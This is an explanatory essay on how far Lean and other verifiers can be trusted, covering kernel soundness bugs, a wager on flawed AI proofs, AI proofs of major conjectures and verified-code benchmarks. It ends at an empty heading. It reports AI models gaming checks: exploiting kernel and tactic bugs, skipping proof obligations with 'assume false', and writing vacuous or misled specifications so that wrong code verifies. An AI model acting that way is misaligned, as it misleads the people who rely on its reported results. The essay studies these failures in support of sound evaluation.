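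The remaining route was the memory fault in Lean's runtime. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make that counter overflow. The kernel might then keep using an object after the runtime had released its memory.

The official kernel was vulnerable to all four faults in this table. The last two columns show how the best-known independent checkers fared.

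| Fault | Fixed | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | 28 July | Week-old version accepted the proof; current version has neither fault | Same fault |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | 21 August | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Failure to recognize a proof | 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Counter overflow in the runtime | 21 August | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

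The third row is a more serious problem for independent checking than the Collatz case, where the attacker had to combine two unrelated faults. This time nanoda accepted the same false proof, apparently because Bailey and the official kernel's developers had overlooked the same case. People who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistake without copying each other's code.

Neither independent checker would have caught all four bugs on its own, but running current versions of both probably would have. This applies only to bugs that people have found. All four also required deliberately constructed input (for Selsam's three, this is according to Lean's September 2026 notes), so they are no reason to doubt a proof that a person wrote in good faith.

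### When the kernel is not at fault

Lean can appear to accept a false theorem even when its kernel works correctly. In versions before 4.20.0, the tactic apply?, which searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal, could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel. A placeholder for the missing proof and a type-level mismatch together suppressed the usual "sorry" warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

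The effect on the miniF2F score was tiny, since one problem is worth 0.4 percentage points. The case matters more because it shows that a model trained on the checker's verdicts can produce "proofs" that contain nothing for a kernel to check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the bug among the problems that Comparator does not solve, which is hard to reconcile with their own description. Comparator looks for the theorem in the exported file, and a theorem that never passed the kernel should not be there.

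In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one of Lean's low-level functions for cutting up text gave different results in its logical definition and in compiled code. The proof used native evaluation to derive a contradiction from this mismatch. The company found the mismatch while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch five days later.

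The kernel followed its rules here, and a reader who printed the theorem's axioms would have seen an extra axiom for the compiled result.

Memory faults in the runtime are harder to classify. The kernel's code may be correct while the runtime executes it incorrectly, and the proof may contain no suspicious axiom. *who watches the watchers* reports another such fault in the same runtime as the counter overflow, a memory overflow found during tests of lean-zip, a verified compression program.

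### A smaller kernel or more of them

Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He questions why Lean's kernel is designed to do so much, while acknowledging that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that a new one could turn up tomorrow. The kernels of Lean and Rocq take in definitions of data types and recursive functions, generate the rules for reasoning about them, and evaluate the functions. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel constructs new types from existing ones and proves the same rules as theorems. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

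If Lean's kernel generates a wrong rule, the rule becomes part of the logic, whereas code outside a small kernel would have to prove the rule first and would fail. The summer's bugs fit this argument well, since both the Collatz bug and the inconsistent equality answers affected the machinery for data types. Until August, Lean's kernel also installed its generated rules without checking them. It now checks their types and confirms that each computation step preserves those types.

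A small kernel has drawbacks, though. Developers have to build recursive functions from a much simpler logic, which is laborious, and proofs that depend on calculation become slower if the kernel can't evaluate functions itself. Many users of Lean and Rocq also want their definitions to run as programs. A small kernel also doesn't help if the runtime corrupts memory. The seven proofs of False that Opus 4.6 found in Rocq are consistent with Paulson's view, but it found none in Lean in the same experiment, even though Lean's kernel is similarly ambitious, so such counts are weak evidence about design.

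De Moura puts more weight on having many kernels that agree. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), he announced that version 4.35.0 of Lean comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs all of them on a project. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, so that such a fault can't silently change the verdict.

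One of the additional kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. (Because of Gödel's theorem, some consistency assumption is unavoidable.) Con-leche is also fast, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

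A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels deliberately share an algorithm that has been proved correct, but they use different compilers and runtimes, which the correctness proof does not cover. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both kernels.

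The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Bugs in that kernel prompted the effort, but other kernels can check the proof too. Relying on the official kernel for this one proof seems much less risky than trusting a large unverified kernel with every proof.

The two positions have also moved closer together. Breitner reports that Lean's developers are simplifying its logic to make checkers easier to write. He has also developed lean-inductive-models, a tool that takes steps towards translating Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones that a simpler checker can validate. The tool catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

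### A very large proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends almost entirely on proof checkers.

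*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and Lean4Lean each accepted every module when replaying them one by one, and nanoda and con-leche accepted the full exported proof. The project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-function mismatch that Trail of Bits exploited, but a proof that used native evaluation would have depended on an additional axiom.

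According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the official kernel's check of the full export and an end-to-end check were still running on 22 November. By then the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed the proof in a joint statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for such confidence, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. nanoda's record in August shows that this is not always so. con-leche's consistency proof helps a good deal, although Claude models wrote both that kernel and the theorem it was checking.

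### The 48-hour wager

Two specialists in formal methods have made a one-year, $256 bet on whether a flawed AI proof will fool experts. For the "yes" side to win, someone must publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and claims a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it, and the flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

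The bettor on the "yes" side has about eight years' experience in formal methods and also works in cybersecurity. They argue that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a program can score the results, and that models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs on purpose or found some because a model cheated during training. Attacks on computers have also exploited things nobody had thought to protect, including the physics of memory chips.

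The bettor on the "no" side, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would quickly find the trick in a suspicious proof. An exploit has to look normal under every kind of inspection, and most don't. If someone writes the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code, for example, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel, and a program could run this test on every definition in a project. The code needed to bypass Lean's normal checks is distinctive, so a text search will often find it. Once Comparator has exported a proof, the file contains only inert data, so investigators can examine it without running the author's code.

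Breitner's experience favours the "no" side. As of December 2026 he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. The three `apply?` proofs are a partial counterexample, since nobody seems to have asked for them, but they used a fault in a tactic, not in the kernel. Reviewers of Kumar's file could also tell that it was cheating. Gopinathan's report came three days after the file was published, which is longer than the bet requires, but experts may not have been studying it for all of that time.

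The "no" side worries most about size, because a small trick that is easy to find in a small file is much harder to find among millions of lines. Automatic tests can cover a file of any length, but they check only for tricks that somebody has anticipated. Both bettors have cases like the Riemann proof in mind, and it would be a strong candidate for the "yes" side if somebody found a flaw in it. The checks completed by 22 November had found none, and no other proof that meets the terms seems to have come to light by early December.

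The "yes" side may well be more likely to win through a mistake in the formal statement than through an exploit. The person betting against it admits to having thought little about this possibility. An exploit has to get past several kernels, one of which has a consistency proof, but every kernel will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Expert reviewers have already missed such mistakes in translations of a single sentence.

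## Comparing the checked theorem with the published claim

An announcement that Lean has verified a theorem usually describes it in ordinary language, and the description can claim more than the kernel checked, even when nobody intends to mislead. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) reports that amateurs were starting to present Lean code as evidence for their proofs, and that mathematicians were using AI to translate proofs into Lean without knowing Lean well. In both cases, the person making the claim may be unable to read the statement that Lean accepted.

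### From the announcement to the Lean code

To compare the checked theorem with the published claim, a reader first needs the theorem's exact name, its file and the version of the project. A large project contains thousands of theorems, and one whose name resembles the published claim may be only a special case of it. Lean can print a theorem's complete statement, including hypotheses that the author declared earlier in the file.

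Next, the reader replaces each of the project's own terms with its definition until only familiar concepts remain. Suppose the theorem is that the equations of fluid motion have a smooth solution. If the project's definition allows a solution to end at some time T, the theorem may be an old result about short times rather than an answer to the famous open problem, which concerns solutions that last forever.

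Lean's printed list of axioms does not include a theorem's hypotheses, so a reader has to check both. An author who can't prove a difficult lemma can assume it as a hypothesis, and the theorem will still depend only on the three standard axioms. Definitions can also hide hypotheses. If a project defines a "flow" as a velocity field whose speed stays below some limit, every theorem about flows assumes that limit.

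The reader still has to check which parts of the paper the Lean proof covers. It may cover only one theorem out of five. Even if it covers the main theorem, it may use a different argument from the written proof, and Lean does not check whether the two match.

If someone else has written a formal statement of the problem, a reader can put it in Comparator's trusted file and test whether the submission proves it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains formal statements of all four versions of this problem about fluids. Someone still has to check those statements, but only once per problem, and they are less likely to contain a mistake that happens to suit a particular proof.

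### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Nguyễn (2025) announced in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied within the hour that before anyone celebrated, someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the formal statement was right, and someone had to check that the literature didn't already contain a solution. A few hours later Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement matched a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, and "the one AI solved is the easier one".

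Both versions start with different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, all at least 3, that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

They ask whether one can write every sufficiently large number n as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{(easier)}\quad & n=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j\ge 0}\varepsilon_{ij}\,d_i^{\,j}\\
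\text{(harder)}\quad & n=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j\ge k}\varepsilon_{ij}\,d_i^{\,j}\quad\text{for any fixed } k\ge 1
\end{aligned}$$

Each ε is 0 or 1. The harder version also assumes that the bases have no common factor, but the important difference is the lowest exponent. The easier version allows exponent 0, so every base d supplies a 1 (since d⁰ = 1), while the harder version excludes these terms.

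With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for instance, the easier version allows 5 = 4 + 1, but 5 is impossible without the ones. The ones can matter for large numbers too. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 narrowly satisfy the inequality, and their powers produce every whole number if the ones are included. Without the ones, every sum is even, which is why the harder version has to rule out common factors.

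Including 1 as a power of each base also makes a short proof possible. The proof goes through all the powers in increasing order. When it reaches a power x, the formula for a geometric series shows that the earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So if sums of the earlier powers produce every number up to their total, including x leaves no gap, and the step can be repeated forever. If the powers start at dᵏ instead, the totals fall short by a fixed amount, and gaps can appear that this argument doesn't fill.

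According to Bloom, the easier version comes from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to address it. Bloom put the easier problem at the level of a mathematics competition. He had posted it on his website without trying to solve it, and he doubted that anyone else had tried seriously. The problem had been open for almost thirty years, but that is weak evidence that it was difficult.

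Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the solved version as weaker than Erdős intended, which goes further than the evidence. Bloom thinks Erdős may have miswritten the harder question in 1997, but calls this pure speculation. The Lean statement shows that the exponent starts at 0, but not which question Erdős had in mind.

### What OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem says

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that such a flow can break down. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, had found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

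OpenAI's main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force acting only in a bounded region of space and time makes a fluid initially at rest speed up without limit as time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. No smooth solution with bounded energy can then exist for all time.

The prize requires a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no external force acts, in infinite space (A) and in a space that repeats (B). Under statements C and D, no smooth solution exists for some smooth starting state and some smooth force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

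The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the applied force the crux, and leaves open whether a breakdown under such a force meets the official formulation. The wording of C and D answers this, because both allow a force. But A and B are about fluids without one, so OpenAI's theorem doesn't refute them. Someone who reads only that "the Navier–Stokes problem is solved" might conclude that a fluid left to itself can break down, which the theorem doesn't show. (The Next Web also takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. The text of the theorem is much better evidence.)

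### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Lean version all but guarantees the result's correctness. This is fair for the theorem, but it is less clear what the Lean version shows about the written proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two versions by hand and used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They describe two and leave open whether there are more. The smaller is in Lemma 8.6, where one version has m + 4 and the other has m + 5. The larger is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, a uniqueness result. Uniqueness is needed because the breakdown of one solution doesn't rule out a better-behaved solution with the same force.

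The proof takes two solutions and tries to show that the difference w between their velocities is zero. Along the way it has to bound the effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. Call this effect F. Let B measure the size of w in the ball and A how sharply w varies there, and let C stand for a constant. The two bounds are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{paper:}\quad & |F|\le \frac{C}{R}\Big[(B+1)\,B^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B^{3/4}\Big]\\
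\text{Lean:}\quad & |F|\le C\Big[(B^{1/2}+1)\Big(\frac{A}{R}+\frac{1}{R^{2}}\Big)+R^{-7/4}B^{3/4}\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also contains A, which is absent from the paper's bound. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about them, which requires an extra derivative and so introduces A. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route because it was easier to prove from scratch in Lean, where it couldn't simply cite the theorem.

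A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two bounds probably doesn't affect the result. A standard inequality bounds B by a constant times A + 1/R, so both right-hand sides grow at most like A^(3/2)/R when A is large. Viscosity contributes a term of order A² that works in the opposite direction and outweighs this growth, and the remainder vanishes as R increases.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the company confirmed the discrepancy, which the team had found after two weeks of detailed checking.

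OpenAI gives a plausible reply and concedes the main point. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them. Bastounis and colleagues explain how the Lean proof can easily end up different from the paper's. An AI system revises its Lean code until the code proves the theorem, and it isn't rewarded for following the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to replace it, and Lean's final verdict looks the same as if the step had been right.

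They say in their abstract that this kind of verification may offer no confidence in the written argument. That seems too strong as a general rule. A Lean proof at least shows that the paper's conclusion is true, and if it uses most of the same lemmas, it also supports those lemmas. They looked for mismatches and found two, which doesn't show how much of the 166-page manuscript matches the Lean proof. They also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, but haven't examined it in the same detail.

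They also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. In their example, an author defines n as the least number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If there is no such n, r doesn't exist, but Mathlib defines the least element of an empty set as 0, so Lean sets r = 1 and accepts the remark. No program can decide in every case whether such an n exists. But a careful translator could require a proof that n exists before using it, so the difficulty would appear as a missing proof instead of a mistranslation. Their theorem is also about all possible inputs, and human translators are no better able to decide every case.

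When asked specifically about this bound, GPT-6 Astra described both differences in about three minutes. The team already knew where to look by then, so this isn't a fair comparison with their two weeks. Still, it suggests that publishers could use a model to compare every numbered lemma with its checked version before release, and have a person follow up on the differences.

### The 722 manuscripts

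On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, but the number of manuscripts with a Lean proof could be quite different.

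OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another fourteen, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Scientific American credits outside experts.

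None of these reports states whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A complete and faithful proof seems unlikely, because OpenAI could then have kept the result and repaired the text. There may have been a partial formalization, or a formal proof of a different but closely related statement. A label such as "formalized in Lean" is therefore of limited use unless it names the theorem and links it to a specific claim in the manuscript.

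A project by Meta shows how inaccurate such labels can be. In spring 2026 the company claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. For one book, Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements were formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder seemed to be only those already in Mathlib.

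Many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof and depend on fallible judges. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose comments Infobae reports, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the unformalized ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been a good policy, and it would also have shown how unevenly formalization covers mathematics. Buzzard looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts, and only one had a formal proof, probably because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that advanced number theory needs, which he had pointed out in the discussion of problem 124.

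OpenAI's next major claim gave readers even less to compare. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum positive energy for the theory's particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

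### Correct proofs that teach little

Many mathematicians accept that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is true but are still unhappy with it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the community seems to agree the proof is correct. But he says "the paper doesn't teach us much", because it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford has found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper. He and 24 other Fields Medalists signed a statement in September calling solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight.

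The complaint is about the value of the proof, so it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Researchers had hoped that work on this problem would give them new tools for studying turbulence, and knowing only that the theorem is true provides none. That knowledge still has some value, since nobody needs to spend more years trying to rule out a breakdown under a smooth force. Gómez-Serrano also thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

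Whether readers can understand a proof seems to depend more on its length and exposition than on whether a machine found it. Aristotle's solution of problem 124 was short, and a forum user soon posted an explanation that people could follow. Readers then learned how the proof worked and that the problem had been easy.

The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found makes a long proof harder to learn from. A reader stuck on a step in the paper would look it up in the Lean code, but at the pressure bound they would find a different inequality with a different proof. One remedy is to write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check this translation too. That is true, but the translator would at least be explaining an argument that Lean has checked in full, and could settle any doubt about a step by going back to the code.

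## Verifying programs

A claim that a program works can also go beyond what a checker accepted, and people rely on that claim every time the program runs. To verify a program, someone writes a specification and uses a verifier or proof assistant to establish that every run of the program meets it.

### From code to proof obligations

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what callers must ensure before calling it, and the postcondition is what the function guarantees when it returns. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, marks them with the words "requires" and "ensures". Tools such as Frama-C for C, OpenJML for Java and Verus for Rust support similar specifications in ordinary languages.

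The function below sorts a list a of n whole numbers, with positions counted from 0, by building up a second list r.

```
sort(a):
    r := empty list
    i := 0
    while i < n:
        r := insert(a[i], r)
        i := i + 1
    return r
```

The helper insert(x, r) puts x just before the first larger number in r, or at the end if there isn't one. Its precondition is that r is already in order, since inserting 2 into [3, 1] gives [2, 3, 1], which is still out of order. Its postcondition is that the new list is in order and contains everything in r plus one more x.

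The sort itself should work on any list, so it needs no precondition. Its postcondition is

$$r_j \le r_k \ \text{ for all } j<k, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \#_v(r)=\#_v(a)\ \text{ for every number } v,$$

where #ᵥ counts how often v occurs in a list. In words, the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input.

The loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't examine each case separately. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. One method, given in University of Maryland lecture notes, is to replace the length of the list in the postcondition with the loop's counter. For the sort, this gives "r is in order and is a rearrangement of the first i numbers of a". The invariant also includes 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

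From the code, the specification and the invariant, the verifier generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true for the program to be correct. The main ones here are:

- **Start:** the empty list is in order and is a rearrangement of the first 0 numbers of a.
- **Each pass:** if the invariant holds and i < n, then insert(a[i], r) is in order and is a rearrangement of the first i + 1 numbers.
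- **End:** if the invariant holds and i < n is false, the postcondition holds. (In that case i = n, so r is a rearrangement of all of a.)

The verifier also has to show that a[i] exists whenever the loop reads it, that r is in order whenever the loop calls insert, and that the loop eventually stops. It stops because n − i falls with every pass and never goes below 0.

According to Instituto Superior Técnico's course slides *Software Specification*, Dafny generates its obligations in an intermediate language, Boogie, and passes them to an external solver. This is normally an SMT solver, which looks for values that make an obligation's hypotheses true and its conclusion false. If no such values exist, the obligation holds. If the solver stops without an answer, the program may still be correct, as a blog post on sorting notes (Dafny, 2023). The usual remedy is to add a stronger invariant or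 an intermediate step that the solver can prove separately. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a proof of each obligation and the kernel checks it.

### Why "in order" is not enough

If the sort's postcondition required only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and the verifier would correctly accept it. In a similar exercise from Appel (2013), students rewrite a sorting function to fill the array with zeros, prove that the result is sorted, and then repair the specification.

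A specification for a sorting program is too weak if it requires only that the output be in order and have the same length as the input, because a program that returns all zeros satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input is also too weak, because it permits [1, 2, 2] as the output for [2, 1, 1]. Requiring each value to occur the same number of times in the input and output rules out both errors, and for whole numbers it leaves exactly one correct output for each input. The specification still doesn't restrict how long the program takes.

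A precondition can also be too strong. If the sort could assume that a is already in order, it could return a unchanged. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model wrote a specification with both kinds of mistake for a Java function that swaps upper and lower case. The specification covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so it would allow "b" to become "Q". OpenJML verified the function against this specification. OpenJML also accepts the specification "ensures true", which every result satisfies.

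### Which parts a model can write safely

A language model can safely write loop invariants, lemmas, termination arguments and proofs, because the verifier checks them all. If a model leaves "rearrangement" out of the invariant for the sort, the "end" obligation fails because nothing connects r with a. If the model instead writes that r always contains all of a, the "start" obligation fails for any nonempty list. A model can also safely write the specification of an internal helper such as insert, because the verifier checks it against the helper's code and at every call.

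The verifier doesn't check the specification of the whole program against anything. That specification includes every definition it uses, so a model that redefines "in order" as always true has changed the specification, even if the text of the postcondition stays the same. A model can draft a specification, but someone then has to test and review it like any other formal statement.

Verifiers also provide ways to skip a proof, and models use them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, scanned model-written code for commands such as "assume false", which makes any obligation provable, and kept the models from editing the specifications. They also anticipated that a model might turn a specification into a comment by opening a comment in the block of code before it and closing it in the block after, but no model did this.

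One can test a specification on examples before using it, as *VERINA* (2025) does. The postcondition should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. When the input to the sort is [2, 1, 1], it should accept [1, 1, 2] and reject the empty list and [1, 2, 2]. These three examples expose every weak postcondition for the sort discussed above.

### Writing code for a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for code that verifies. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language reached 68%, 31% and 18%. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

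Those results are from September 2025, and models have since improved. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model has to restore missing invariants and assertions in existing programs. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for a system that uses the verifier's messages to repair its attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that this benchmark tests only local repairs. It doesn't test whether a model can fix a specification or work across a large code base.

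Textbook algorithms are harder. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications for 77 of them in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The verifier accepted Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny solutions to 43, but only 31 of these also passed a judging model that checked for cheating and for use of the requested algorithm. Some solutions in the study assumed a contradiction, which a pipeline can reject automatically. Others implemented a simpler, slower algorithm than the one requested. Those programs may still be correct, since bubble sort and merge sort, for example, both meet the same specification of what a program returns.

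*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested how well models write specifications for C functions that manipulate memory directly. About 92% of the generated preconditions and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the results verified. Most errors came from a lack of knowledge about how the verifier works.

Faults in the given specifications make all these success rates harder to interpret. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones, so roughly a quarter solved a different task from the intended one. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by Harmonic that 10% of the specifications in the VERINA benchmark contain errors.

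### When the model writes the specification too

Verification rates are even less informative when the model being tested writes the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published pipeline that writes programs in Dafny and then converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the prompt had none either, and instead listed expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

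Vempaty and colleagues automatically checked whether each remaining program has a postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. This check can reject a good postcondition that is written out in full, so 1.9% is not the share of accepted programs with meaningful specifications. That share is at most 5.3%, because the other 94.7% of accepted programs have no postcondition.

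Their own pipeline requires such a reference, but 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks. The definition that a postcondition refers to can be far too weak. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the definition of a correct result requires only that the result isn't negative, so returning 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

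Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, compared models' specifications with lists of requirements written by people. For each requirement, an automatic check asks whether it follows from the model's postcondition. For preconditions the direction is reversed: the intended precondition must imply the model's, so that the program covers every input it should. Across four languages and four models, 71.0% of programs verified against the model's own specification, but only 44.1% both verified and covered every requirement. (The check gives no credit for a specification it can't parse, so it may miss some good ones.)

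More complete specifications can also make verification harder. When Qian and colleagues had the model Kimi-K2.7-Code list the requirements before writing its Rust specifications, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of programs that verified fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. A pipeline that selects specifications only by whether the programs verify would therefore favour less complete ones.

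A model that is given a program may copy the program's bugs into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. The models received the contest problem and one program, without being told whether the program was correct. Frama-C generated proof obligations from the model's specification, and two SMT solvers tried to prove them.

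Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification classified as faithful to the problem. More seriously, some wrong programs passed verification. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures, assuming that half the programs in a collection are correct.

| Model | Correct programs that verified | Wrong programs that verified | Chance that a verified program is correct |
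|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Wang and colleagues classify 74 of these as too weak and 111 as misled, meaning they describe what the faulty program does. The labels came from running test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

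A specification copied from the code can be easier to prove than one based on the problem, as one of the correct programs shows. The program counts the cells in a shape that grows by one layer at a time, and it returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote that formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C verified it immediately. When it was also given the problem, it followed the problem and defined the count layer by layer, and the solvers couldn't prove that the formula matches this definition. The second specification was still more informative, because Frama-C would have verified a formula copied from the program even if it were wrong.

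### What a verified program still depends on

Even with the right specification, users have to trust several parts of the verifier. One is the generator of proof obligations, which must describe the programming language correctly. For example, a binary search may compute the midpoint of two positions as (lo + hi)/2. This is correct for mathematical integers, but with 32-bit integers, lo + hi can exceed the largest possible value. If the generator ignores this limit, the verifier will accept a program that fails on very long lists.

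The solver must also be correct, because Dafny normally accepts its answer without a certificate. That solver is usually z3, one of the four solvers in which Philipp found wrong answers.

A verified program is of little use until a compiler translates it, and the result then runs on a runtime, an operating system and hardware. A mathematical theorem in Lean, by contrast, doesn't need a compiled version of the objects it describes. Proving a program correct in Lean avoids the SMT solver and the obligation generator, but leaves the compiler and the runtime in the trusted base.

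### Fuzzing lean-zip

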